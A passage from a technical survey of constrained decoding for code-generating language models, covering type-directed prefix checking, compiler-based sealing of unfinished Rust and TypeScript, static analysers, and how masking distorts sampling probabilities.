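| `.toString()` | accept | accept | the first argument becomes a string |

CodeLlama 34B, one of the models in the experiments, generated `, 10)` when unconstrained. The type checker rejects this text at the comma, which would end the first argument while it is still a number. To judge the last option, the checker searches for a path from `number` to `string`. The member `toString` leads from `number` to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no arguments and returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. One path is enough, so the checker allows `.toString`, which CodeLlama generated before completing the program correctly.

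The same search determines what can follow the unfinished line `let best: number = xs` in `maxOf`. Since `xs` is a `number[]`, indexing it or taking its `.length` gives a `number`, so the checker allows `[` and `.` but rejects a semicolon. It accepts both `xs[0]` and `xs.length`, although the length of a list is a strange starting value for its maximum.

The result is reliable only if the checker's table of members is accurate. Mündler and colleagues describe a second path from `number` to `string`, through a member `isFinite` of `num`. But JavaScript numbers have no such member, since `isFinite` belongs to the `Number` object. A checker whose table contained that entry would accept `num.isFinite`, which cannot be completed into well-typed code.

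### Why the search needs pruning

Marking visited types keeps the search from looping, but the search can still run forever because the graph can be infinite. In TypeScript, every value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns a value of the same type. The `valueOf` of a `number` has type `() => number`, the `valueOf` of that function has type `() => () => number`, and so on, with a new type at each step.

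Mündler and colleagues therefore skip some types. They define the depth of a type as the number of function layers around it, so `number` has depth 0 and `() => number` has depth 1. The root is the type inside all the layers, here `number`. The search skips S if both of these hold:

- depth(S) > max(depth(T), depth(G));
- the search has already met the root of S.

(The formula in their appendix has depth(S) where depth(G) belongs, so it would never skip anything. Their explanation gives the version above.)

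In the search from `number` to `string`, both types have depth 0. The search skips `() => number` because it is deeper and its root is already known. It explores `() => string`, which is equally deep but has a new root, and calling a function of that type gives the goal, `string`.

Pruning can't make the search accept a prefix that has no well-typed completion. The search returns yes only after it finds a path to the goal, and removing edges creates no new paths. The proof turns such a path into program text by filling in any missing arguments with literals. This guarantee holds for any pruning rule.

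Pruning can cause false rejections, though, because the only path to the goal may lead through a skipped type. The rule is based on the idea that a function returning T gives access to nothing that T doesn't already offer. This isn't strictly true in TypeScript, where functions have their own members, such as `length`. Mündler and colleagues accept this because the skipped types are complicated and rare in practice.

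### Errors in the working checker

False rejections come from missing language features as well as from pruning. Biagiola and colleagues ran the prefix checker on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the TypeScript compiler had accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%. They do not report how many rejections were due to pruning and how many to missing features, but the example they examine is a call to a function defined later.

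Some false rejections are deliberate. This version of `maxOf` compiles and is correct:

```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  return xs.reduce((a, b) => a > b ? a : b);
}
```

The checker rejects it because `a`, the first parameter of a function passed to `reduce`, has no type annotation. Requiring one prevents a common mistake. When a program uses `reduce` to build a list from an empty one, TypeScript may infer that the list can never hold anything and then reject any attempt to add a number. Gemma 2 9B made this mistake when inserting a separator between the elements of a list, and the required annotation led it to a version that compiled. The rule excludes some correct programs but reduces the number of broken ones, which may help a weak model more than a strong one.

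The TypeScript version also misses some dead ends, despite the proof for the small language. Biagiola and colleagues report that, excluding timeouts, 0.69% of constrained programs were invalid. This doesn't fit their results for Qwen-2.5-32B on HumanEval at low randomness, where 9.1% of constrained programs did not compile but at most 3.5% of runs hit a limit. Checker crashes, which they mention elsewhere, may explain part of the difference.

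### What the constraint changed

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models: Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B), DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. All six date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often today's strongest models make errors. The tasks were the TypeScript versions of HumanEval (159 tasks, four samples each) and MBPP (384 tasks, one sample each), or 1,020 samples per model. Each run could use up to 1,000 tokens and 300 seconds.

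Only about 6% of compile errors across the experiments were syntax errors. When the models wrote code from a task description, even a perfect grammar check would have removed only 9.0% of compile errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP. The type constraint removed 74.8% and 56.0%, according to the caption of the results table. The main text gives 75.3% and 52.1%, which are the averages of the table's rows. Across the six models, the constraint reduced the number of programs that did not compile from 540 to 211.

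Many of the remaining errors come from runs that never finished. In one, CodeLlama began to generate a call to `.sort` on a number. The checker blocked it, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding string operations without completing the function.

Correctness improved far less. The share of programs that passed all tests (pass@1, with one attempt per task) rose by 3.5% in relative terms, or about 1.9 percentage points.

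### Most failing programs already compiled

The counts for Gemma 2 27B show why the gain was so small. Without constraints, the model passed the tests on 69.5% of the 636 HumanEval samples and 70.6% of the 384 MBPP samples. It failed on the other 307, 194 from HumanEval and 113 from MBPP. Of these failures, 35 did not compile (15 from HumanEval and 20 from MBPP). The other 272 (89%) were well-typed programs that did the wrong thing, so even an exact type checker would have accepted every prefix of them.

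With the constraint, the number of programs that did not compile fell from 35 to 9. The pass rates rose to 71.2% and 72.1%, a gain of 17 correct programs. Because Mündler and colleagues kept every unconstrained program that compiled, all 17 must be among the 26 that compiled only with the constraint. The constraint therefore repaired 17 of 307 failures, or about 6%. If all 35 programs that originally failed to compile had become correct, the overall pass rate would have risen from 69.9% to 73.3%, which is the most any type constraint applied in this way could have achieved.

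For Gemma 2 2B, compile errors make up a larger share. It failed on 680 samples, and 170 of them, exactly a quarter, did not compile. The constraint made 99 of these compile, but only 15 passed the tests. The same calculation works for the other models:

| Model | Failures | Did not compile | Failures that compiled | Newly compiling | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 680 | 170 | 75% | 99 | 15 |
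| Gemma 2 9B | 409 | 75 | 82% | 52 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 307 | 35 | 89% | 26 | 17 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 331 | 58 | 82% | 34 | 21 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 597 | 166 | 72% | 97 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 221 | 36 | 84% | 21 | 15 |

Across all six models, 79% of failing programs compiled, and the constraint repaired 115 of 2,545 failures, or 4.5%. The weaker models made more type errors, but fixing them seldom produced a correct program. Only 15% of the newly compiling programs from Gemma 2 2B were correct, compared with 65% for the 27B model and 71% for Qwen2.5. A likely reason is that a strong model's type error is often a slip in an otherwise sound program, while a weak model's program tends to have other faults too.

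Even these gains may overstate the type checker's effect. Programs that did not compile got a second attempt under the constraint, but the results don include a second attempt without it, and some programs might have compiled on a plain retry.

The constraint helped more in the other two tasks. When the models translated Python functions into TypeScript, it raised the pass rate by 5.0% in relative terms. Some of the errors it prevented came from using Python conventions in TypeScript. For example, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` without an argument, which Python allows and TypeScript doesn't, and the checker forced it to supply one. In the repair task, each model received a program that did not compile and the compiler's message. The relative gain was 37.0%, or about 7.6 percentage points, which is unsurprising because every case starts with a compile error. But the best model, Qwen2.5, already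 turned 65.4% of the broken HumanEval programs into correct ones without the constraint, compared with 71.2% with it.

Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models make fewer type errors on short tasks like these, but argue that the method helps more with harder tasks and less common languages. They cite a benchmark of difficult Rust problems on which 18% of the programs from OpenAI's o1-mini and 27% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not compile. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date too. Developers can estimate how much a type check could help by repeating the calculation above for their own model and tasks, using only the number of failing programs and how many of them do not compile.

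### What the check costs

The type constraint increased the median time per task by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The implementation was unoptimised Python, and a faster one could reduce this overhead.

The increase is far smaller than it would be with complete masks, because the checker draws one token from the model, checks it, and draws another only if the first fails. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the first token passed in 99.4% of cases. When the checker instead tested every token in the vocabulary at each step, every task hit the five-minute limit. Precomputed tables make full masks quick to build for a fixed grammar, but here the set of allowed names and types changes with almost every declaration.

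### A language designed for the checker

The false rejections above occur because TypeScript contains far more than the checker covers. Choosing a smaller language can avoid this. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) introduces sLua, a strongly typed and much reduced version of the scripting language Lua, and a checker for it called a Tree of Parsers. Both were designed for a video game that generates new abilities during play, when no programmer can fix a broken script.

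The checker uses a separate small grammar for each sLua construct, such as a declaration, a number expression or a list of arguments. Each grammar has slots for information that depends on the program so far, and the checker fills them from the type environment whenever it starts a parser for that construct. A context-free grammar can describe what is allowed at one place in one program, even though it can't describe all of sLua's typing rules at once.

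Suppose a script contains `local range: number = user.`, where `user` is a character in the game. Because `range` is declared as a number, the checker starts a parser for number expressions. It then searches the graph of types for members of `user` that can lead to a number. It allows `health`, which is a number, and `coord`, the character's position, because `coord.x` is a number. It excludes `faction`, which is a string and can't lead to a number.

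A prefix can often continue as one of several constructs. For example, `user.` at the start of a statement may begin an assignment or a function call. The checker then runs a parser for each option as a branch of a tree, passes new text to all of them, and removes a branch when its parser fails. If no branch is left, the prefix can't be completed into a valid program. sLua's rules keep the tree small because a declaration must state its type before the value, so the kind of expression that follows is usually already determined.

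The tree guides the model by producing a regular expression for the next stretch of text. A pattern such as "one or more digits" still matches after each further digit, so the checker can't determine when the number is finished. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore require that no text matching the pattern can be extended into a longer match. The pattern for a number includes the symbol that ends it, such as a semicolon or a plus sign. If a token runs past the end of a pattern, as `({` may do, the checker removes the token and requires the next one to begin with the part that fit.

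The method gives three guarantees, each with a condition:

- If generation finishes, the program is a valid sLua program, and the method can still produce every valid program in the language.
- Checking a program takes time proportional to its length, provided there are limits on the number of variables in scope, nested calls and nested blocks.
- A finished game script always stops and never causes a runtime error, provided it uses only the game's own set of functions.

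No type checker could give the third guarantee for ordinary Lua or TypeScript. In sLua, it comes mostly from restrictions built into the language and the game. The language has no recursion and no lists or other growing data structures, and the game stops every `while` loop after 100 rounds. When a function might find nothing, such as when it looks for a character at a given position, the script passes it code to run only if something is found, so the script never handles an empty value. These restrictions rule out many ordinary programs, including `maxOf`, which takes a list.

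Generation may also never finish. In the experiments, a model had to write four abilities and up to four effects, which could refer to one another. The team ran each method ten times on each of eight task descriptions. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with the checker had the highest success rate, and it failed only when it repeated itself until it reached the 1,500-token limit. The unconstrained models failed mostly because they used undefined variables or made syntax errors.

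The evidence on quality is weaker, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models being compared, scored the scripts, and no tests checked their behaviour. When each model could revise scripts that the checker had rejected, Claude produced 38 scripts that scored 90 or more, compared with 33 for the constrained Qwen model. The constraint also slowed Qwen from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second.

The tree can also check code that a model has already written. Li, Rahili and Zhao suggest using it as a reward in training but did not try this. A team can use their method only if it is free to choose its programming language.

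For richer sets of rules, *AGDecode* uses a solver. It translates the unfinished syntax tree into logical clauses, and the solver checks whether the missing parts can be filled in without any errors, though it may fail to find an answer. Someone must still write the language's rules in a new form. Compilers for Rust and full TypeScript already contain those rules, and placeholder methods use the compilers directly.

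## Using an ordinary compiler or static analyser on unfinished code

A compiler accepts only whole programs, so a tool must first complete the prefix with dummy code. It then compiles the result and treats an error as evidence against the prefix. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues built such a tool for Rust, a language with strict rules on how parts of a program share memory. They call the step that completes the prefix a sealor. Theirs has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with about 600,000 in the part of the Rust compiler that a full reimplementation would have to match.

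### Closing a prefix with placeholders

Adding only the missing punctuation isn't enough. If the model has written `maxOf` as far as `let best: number = xs`, a semicolon and a brace would produce two errors, a list assigned to a number and a missing return, though the model could still avoid both. A usable sealor therefore leaves out text whose meaning is still open, and adds a placeholder that fits any context:

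```ts
declare function hole<T>(): T;

function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  return hole();
}
```

The declaration of `hole` promises a value of whatever type the context requires, so the return statement causes no error. The unfinished line is gone, because even the name `xs` could still grow into a longer one. Once the model writes the semicolon, the statement is finished and the sealor copies it unchanged:

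```ts
function maxOf(xs: number[]): number {
  let best: number = xs;
  return hole();
}
```

Now the compiler reports one error, the mismatch between list and number, and no later text can remove it.

### A borrowing error in Rust

The main example of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues is a function that strips a header from a message and formats the rest for a log. With a header of eight bytes, suppose the model has written this much:

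```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    let prio = tag.
```

In Rust, `&` borrows a value, which means it creates a reference that gives access to the value without copying it. Any number of references may read a value at the same time, but code that changes the value needs sole access to it. Here `tag` borrows the first part of `msg`, and `drain` then deletes that part. The first three lines are legal on their own, because a borrow ends at its last use and these lines don't use `tag` after the deletion.

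The fourth line is still harmless at `let prio = tag`, since `tag` could be the start of a longer name, for example that of a function defined further down. The dot settles the matter. It commits the line to the variable `tag`, which then has to remain readable after `drain` has changed the text underneath it. The prefix is now a dead end, and the sealor produces this program from it:

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
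    let tag = &msg[..8];
    msg.drain(..8);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
}
```

The sealor applies three rules here. For an unfinished declaration, it drops `let prio =` and keeps what it can of the right-hand side. For an unfinished member access, it drops the dot and keeps a reference to the value before it. For an unfinished function body, it adds the placeholder `hole_val()`, the Rust counterpart of `hole()` above, and the closing brace.

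The compiler rejects this program because `&tag` uses the borrow after the call to `drain`. The tool maps the message back to the original text, so the placeholder never reaches the model. The model then changes the second line so that `tag` is a copy of the header, which removes the conflict. A compiler run on the finished function would have found the same error four and a half lines later.

### Why a rejection counts for more than a pass

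Write S(c) for the program that the sealor makes from a prefix c. The checker accepts c if the compiler accepts S(c). It makes no false rejections if the sealor has this property:

if some text w makes c followed by w valid, then S(c) is valid.

Equivalently, an error in S(c) proves that c has no valid completion. For this to hold, the sealor may keep only requirements that every valid completion of c must also meet.

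Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues prove the property for Featherweight Rust, a small calculus with variables, blocks, references and Rust's borrowing rules but without conditionals. They also had the proof assistant Lean check the proof. Its placeholder is the unit value ε, which carries no information and satisfies every rule at the places where the sealor puts it. These are the main cases:

| Unfinished text | Result of sealing |
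|---|---|
| nothing yet, or part of a name or number | ε |
| `let mut x =` followed by an unfinished term | the sealed term alone |
| `{ t₁; t₂;` followed by an unfinished term | `{ t₁; t₂;` sealed term `; ε }` |
| a finished term | the same term |

The proof is by cases. For the unclosed block, if some completion is well typed, then t₁ is well typed in the environment at the start of the block, and t₂ is well typed in the environment that results from t₁. The sealed block has the same terms in the same order, so each term has the same environment and is still well typed. The placeholder at the end adds no requirement that could fail.

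Dropping text loses information, so a pass proves less. If the model has started to copy a variable and written half its name, the sealor replaces the whole term with ε. The checker accepts this even when the only variable that starts with those letters no longer holds a value, so it doesn't detect the dead end until the name is complete.

At the end of a statement, however, the check in the calculus is exact. After `{ t₁; t₂;` there is no half-written text to drop, so the sealed program, `{ t₁; t₂; ε; ε }`, starts with the whole prefix. If the compiler accepts this program, the prefix has a valid completion. This argument fails in the middle of a statement, because the sealed program may lack part of what the model wrote. For example, the sealed version of `fmt_msg` no longer contains `let prio =`.

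Detecting an error late does little harm here because the model can still change earlier lines, but constrained decoding can't revise them. After `let prio = tag`, it would have to forbid the dot and push the model towards a longer name that isn't defined yet, even though the sensible fix is on the second line. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore say their Rust checker is unsuitable for constrained decoding.

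They give no full proof for real Rust, because that would require a formal description of everything the compiler does. Instead, they argue for each construct separately and rely on 329 tests of the software. Even a simple function call can be tricky to argue for. Closing the bracket after two of three arguments would cause an argument-count error, so the sealor first uses the compiler to look up how many arguments the function takes, then fills the missing places with `hole_val()`.

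### Errors that later code can cure

Placeholders don't remove every artificial error. If the first line of a program calls `largest(xs)` and the definition of `largest` hasn't been written yet, the compiler reports an undefined name however well the sealor closes the text. Before trusting a diagnostic, a developer therefore needs to check whether text added at the end could make it disappear.

| Diagnostic | What could still cure it | When it becomes final |
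|---|---|---|
| Type mismatch in a finished statement | nothing | at once |
| Too many arguments to a known function | nothing | at once |
| Missing return | a return statement | when the model closes the function |
| Missing method in the implementation of an interface | the method | when the model closes the implementation |
| Unused variable | a later use | when the variable goes out of scope |
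| Type the compiler can't infer yet | a later use that fixes the type | at the end of the function |
| Undefined name, or call to an unknown method | a later definition | usually at the end of the file |

Whether an error message indicates a real mistake can depend on when the check runs. While the body of `maxOf` is open, "missing return" appears only because the sealor added a closing brace. Once the model has written the brace itself, the message describes a real mistake.

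Undefined names are the hardest case, because they can be either common mistakes or correct code whose definitions come later. In `return bset;`, the name is almost certainly a misspelling of `best`. But TypeScript lets a function refer to a top-level constant declared below it, so a later `const bset: number = 3;` would make the program compile. A checker that never rejects a valid prefix therefore can't reject `bset` until the file ends.

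Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues suppress such errors, but only where the missing text could appear. Their tool ignores the complaint about missing methods inside an unfinished implementation and treats it as an error everywhere else, because ignoring an error code throughout the file would also hide genuine errors in finished code. When the model signals the end of the file, the tool stops suppressing errors. Even with this narrow scope, a clean pass at the end of a Rust statement guarantees less than it does in the small calculus, since the compiler may have found an undefined name that the tool ignored.

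### Data-flow checks and linters

The same question applies to analysers that look for more than type errors, such as data-flow analysis, which tracks values along the paths execution can take. Some of its findings concern what happens before a given point, such as reading a variable before giving it a value. In code without loops, that part of the program is already written, so the finding is final. Other findings concern what happens afterwards, such as a result that nothing reads or a file that the program never closes, and one more line can fix these.

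Loops blur the distinction, because text further down runs before the next round begins. Consider this unfinished Rust loop, where `send` takes the buffer `buf` for good:

```rust
while more() {
    send(buf);
```

If the sealor just closed the loop, the compiler would report an error because the second iteration uses a buffer that is no longer there, even though the model may be about to write `buf = String::new();`. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues therefore end the unfinished body with a second kind of placeholder, `panic!()`, which stops the program. Since the loop can then never reach a second iteration, the compiler no longer reports that error, but it still checks everything in the first. They close the missing branch of a conditional in the same way. They can't use `panic!()` everywhere, because the compiler skips borrow checks on code that can never run.

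Security analysers often report that something is missing. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (Shao, Cardei and colleagues, 2026) analyses intermediate versions of a program and labels each weakness by whether its repair replaces or inserts code. Both repairs remain possible for a diffusion model because it can insert code anywhere, whereas a model that writes from left to right can only add code to the end. Such a model can still add a missing call that closes a file, but it cannot add a missing check on user input before a database query it has already written.

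Linters add a different problem because they search for patterns that often indicate poor or unsafe code, and a correct program can contain such a pattern. So an alert may not justify discarding the prefix, even if no later code could remove it. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They ran the pattern-based analyser Semgrep after each line of generated Python, whenever the code so far could be parsed. This is easier in Python than in TypeScript because Python blocks have no closing braces, so the code is often a complete program at the end of a line. When Semgrep raised an alert, they removed the flagged code and told the model about the problem.

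One set of tasks asked for web servers that accept connections from outside their container. Semgrep flags the setting that allows this, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, which makes a server fail its tests. They did so although the prompt told them to put the task first. Results were better on tasks whose solutions tend to contain what the analysers look for. On those tasks, one method raised the share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

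Fewer alerts don't necessarily mean better code either. On those same favourable tasks, guidance by an analyser significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the separate security assessment found a significant gain in only two. Judging a check by its own alerts therefore overstates how much it improves the code.

Static tools also miss some errors no matter how prefixes are handled. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested static tools on generated code that has to use libraries. The tools found between 16% and 70% of all errors, depending on the model and the tasks. After inspecting cases by hand, the researchers estimated that the most static methods could plausibly catch was between 48.5% and 77%.

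### Earlier routes: typed holes and monitors

Before sealing, researchers had tried building gaps into the language. *Hazelnut* (Omar, 2016) describes an editor for a small typed language in which a hole is a valid part of a program and has its own typing rules. If the programmer enters a term whose type doesn't fit, the editor puts the term inside a hole and checks it only when the programmer marks it as finished. In such an editor, `xs` could appear where a number is expected until the programmer extended it to `xs[0]`.

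Omar and others developed this idea into the programming environment Hazel. It inserts holes automatically, and *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (2018) adds rules for running programs that still contain them. Every state of the editor has some type, which is useful to a person who wants help while writing code. But this means that unfinished code can have a type and still be a dead end. To use Hazel as a prefix checker, a developer would have to look for finished terms that still don't fit.

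Typed holes can also help a model before it makes a mistake. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, use Hazel to give a language model type information about the place it has to fill. The limitation is that the language must support typed holes. *Toward Semantic Foundations for Program Editors* (2017) proposed deriving the rules for incomplete programs automatically from those for complete ones, but described this as a plan. Sealing doesn't need this language support because `hole_val()` is ordinary Rust.

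Another approach uses the analysis that code editors already run on unfinished files. When a programmer types a dot after a variable, a program called a language server supplies the editor with a list of the members that may follow. Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors*, use this list to constrain a language model's sampling. After the model writes a dot, their monitor gets the list from the language server and masks every token that doesn't begin or continue a listed name. Once the name is complete, masking stops until the next dot.

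This gives the model information from files it wasn't given, at the point where that information is relevant. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects that became public after the models' training data ended. They drew six samples for each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one sample compiled. The success rate rose from 60.0% to 73.0% for SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 62.7% to 74.3% for OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003. Both models are long out of date. The match with the original code improved much less. On average, SantaCoder's best sample reproduced 34.3% of the original before diverging, up from 32.1%.

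The remaining compile failures are unsurprising, because the monitor checks only the names after a dot. Agrawal and colleagues also built monitors for other rules, such as the number of arguments or a ban on reading a file after closing it, but tried them on only ten examples. They warn that editors analyse partial code with heuristics, which can suggest wrong names and leave out right ones. Programmers can ignore an editor's suggestions, but masking wrongly rejects every correct name that the analysis leaves out, such as the name of a helper method that the model would add to the class later.

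### What early compiler feedback changed

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues compared three ways of writing Rust: without feedback, with compiler messages after each finished attempt, and with additional messages during generation. They ran each of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, twice on every task. With either kind of feedback, a model could make up to 15 or 20 new attempts, depending on the task.

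One set of tasks was to translate 20 C libraries into Rust. These were the libraries left after excluding about 80 that GPT 5.3 Codex and Opus 4.8 could translate without any feedback, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. The other set had 30 small programs that rely on recently changed library functions.

Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of outputs did not compile. Feedback after generation lowered this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during generation lowered it further to 13.1%. Adding feedback during generation reduced failures in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task set and made no difference in the other. The reduction was statistically significant in nine. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from feedback after generation, while adding feedback during generation removed about a third of the remaining failures.

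Correctness improved by less. Averaged over the 14 combinations, the share of outputs that passed their tests was 59.5% with feedback after generation and 63.0% with feedback during it. The results for Opus 4.8 on the translation tasks show where the remaining failures lie:

| Feedback for Opus 4.8 | Does not compile | Compiles but fails the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 16.2% | 32.0% |
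| After generation | 7.5% | 31.5% | 61.0% |
| Also during generation | 2.6% | 35.1% | 62.3% |

The middle column follows from the other two. Early feedback made another 4.9% of outputs compile but raised the share of correct outputs by only 1.3 points. Of the outputs that still failed, 93% compiled, so no compiler check could have caught them.

Early feedback also saved time. Messages after each attempt added an average of 233 seconds per output compared with generation without feedback, while the combined method added 135. The saving came mainly from models that needed many attempts. The average time for a translation fell from 879 to 357 seconds for Qwen 3.5 9B, the smallest of the seven models, but hardly changed for Opus 4.8. Qwen gained less in quality. On the library tasks, 43.3% of its outputs failed to compile with either kind of feedback, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues observe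 that weaker models often write the rejected prefix again.

To measure how early the checker detects a mistake, they replayed 961 faulty files that the models had written without feedback. The checker's median report came 3 lines after the position the compiler gives for the first error in the finished file. The median delay was 14 lines for a simpler checker that waits for each function to end, and 89 for compiling the finished file. Checking inside functions is worth the extra work if an error is worth catching before the model builds on it.

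The average delay was 27.7 lines, much longer than the median. Among the slowest quarter of reports, 90.5% concerned names, imports, methods or functions that the file might still have defined later. The tool is designed not to report such errors until the end.

### Testing a checker for false rejections

The replay used only faulty files, so it shows how late the checker reports an error but not how often it rejects good code. A developer can measure false rejections in the same way as for a grammar checker, by feeding the compiler or analyser existing programs known to compile and pass their tests, piece by piece, and counting how often it rejects them. Each piece should end where the checker would run, whether after each token or each line.

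The checker should be tested on unfinished versions of the sample programs as well as the finished ones. With a sealor, the last check is an ordinary compilation, which a good program passes by definition. The errors arise earlier, from placeholders that don't fit or from diagnostics that later code would have resolved. The sample should come from the model that the checker will supervise, writing freely on the same kind of task. Textbook programs that define everything before using it would never reveal a problem with forward references. Biagiola and colleagues found such a problem in the TypeScript checker when they ran it on a model's own unconstrained output.

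Small error rates add up because the checker runs so often. Suppose it falsely rejects 0.5% of good prefixes, checks once per line, and errs independently each time. A good program of 40 lines then gets through with probability

0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so the checker refuses about 18% of such programs at some point. With 200 lines, it refuses about 63%.

In practice, the errors aren't independent. If a checker rejects code because it calls a function that is not yet defined, it will reject the code again after every line until the definition appears. In 100 programs of 40 lines, a rejection rate of 0.5% amounts to 20 rejected prefixes. Scattered at random, they would affect about 18 programs, but they could all come from one program. The developer should therefore count the programs with at least one rejected prefix as well as the rejected prefixes themselves.

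Counting programs also shows how large the test has to be. If the checker refuses none of 300 programs drawn at random from the intended use, its true refusal rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. After 30 programs without a refusal, the rate could still be almost 10%. When a refusal does occur, the compiler's error code usually identifies the construct that the sealor mishandles. After fixing the sealor, the developer needs fresh programs for the next measurement, because the old ones no longer measure how often unanticipated constructs cause refusals.

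## What to do when a check fails during generation

A developer has to decide what happens when a checker rejects a prefix. The options range from choosing a different next token to generating a new program.

| Response | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mask every forbidden token | checking the whole vocabulary at each step | the model continues with valid but unlikely text |
| Draw a token and redraw if it fails | one check per draw | the same as for masking |
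| Write several programs in parallel, weight them and drop the weak ones | several times the generation work | all of them start in the same bad way |
| Go back to an earlier point and rewrite | generating text again | the model repeats the rejected text |
| Refuse a whole edit and ask for another | another call to the model | a change that needs several edits never gets through |

### Masking and redrawing

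Suppose that after `let best: number = xs` the model gives probability 0.6 to a semicolon and 0.4 to `[`. A type checker rejects the semicolon. Masking sets the semicolon's probability to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens. Here Z is 0.4, so `[` gets probability 1.

Redrawing until a token passes gives exactly the same probabilities as masking, so the two differ only in speed. Redrawing needs no check on tokens the model never draws, but it takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. This is slow when the model strongly prefers forbidden tokens. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by removing each rejected token from later draws at the same step. In a test on generating strings that match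 a pattern, this took 0.13 seconds per string, compared with 6.91 seconds for checking the full vocabulary, with similar accuracy. The sampler typically checked only two or three tokens per step.

### Why masking gets the proportions wrong

Both methods guarantee valid text if the checker catches every dead end and generation finishes. However, the probability of getting a particular valid program is not the same as if the model wrote freely and all invalid programs were thrown away, and the difference can be large.

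Say the model opens a program with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1). If it then writes freely, 1% of A's continuations and 90% of B's turn out valid. Among valid programs, the share that open with A is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9%.

Masking keeps the model's chance of picking opening A at 90%, because each opening has at least one valid completion and the checker allows both. The mask starts blocking nearly all of the model's likely continuations only later, when the opening is already fixed.

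The same thing can be written for a whole program x. Let p(x) be its probability under the unconstrained model, and Z₁, …, Zₙ the values of Z at its n steps. Then masking produces x with probability

q(x) = p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

Sampling freely and discarding invalid programs divides the probability p(x) of every valid program by the same number, the total probability of all valid programs. Masking divides p(x) by a number that depends on the path, which favours programs whose paths passed many blocked tokens. If the invalid continuations of A and B all fail at a single step, masking makes a valid program under A 100 times as likely as before, but one under B only 1.1 times as likely.

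*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls the masked distribution the "locally projected target" and the desired one the "true grammar-conditional target". *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the goal in terms of probability ratios. If the model assigns one valid program twice the probability of another, the constrained sampler should too.

An exact checker doesn't prevent the distortion. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy grammar that allows the string 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. A model that picks each digit at random should produce each of the 17 valid strings equally often, but with masking, half of its outputs are 00000.

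### How to correct the proportions

The ideal correction multiplies the probability of each next token by c, the chance that unconstrained generation after that token would end in a valid program. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives the correct 9% at once. But nobody can compute c exactly for a real language and model, because it depends on every possible continuation. The methods differ in how they estimate c or avoid computing it.

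**Grammar-aligned decoding** estimates c from its own failed samples. Its algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed prefix leads to a valid program. After each sample, it removes the probability of the invalid prefixes it has found, so the estimates fall towards their true values. If A's failures all come at one step, ASAp finds them in a single visit. In real code, they are spread over a huge number of prefixes, and ASAp has to visit each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

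Özgü and colleagues estimate c in advance. They generate 1,000 outputs from the model without constraints, record the state of the parser and lexer at every token, and label each token by whether the finished output parsed. A small model trained on these records then adjusts the masked probabilities. The estimate is rough, since two prefixes with the same parser state may continue very differently, but using it takes little compute.

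**Sequential Monte Carlo** writes several programs in parallel, which statisticians call particles. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each particle by one token under the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by Z for that step.
3. When the weights have become very uneven, draw a new set of particles in proportion to weight, so that good ones are copied and bad ones disappear.

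Masking divided the program's probability by the product of these Z values, so multiplying by the same product cancels the distortion. However, the weights can only choose among the programs that were sampled. With ten particles in the A and B example, all ten open with A 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and then no weighting can select a program that opens with B. Overall, picking one of the ten by weight gives a program that opens with A about 39% of the time, far below the 90% from masking alone but still well above the correct 9%.

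**Adaptive weighted rejection sampling**, the method of Lipkin and colleagues, supplies the weights when the sampler redraws tokens and so never sees Z. After one token passes, the sampler keeps drawing until another does, without returning rejected tokens to the pool. It then estimates Z as

(1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

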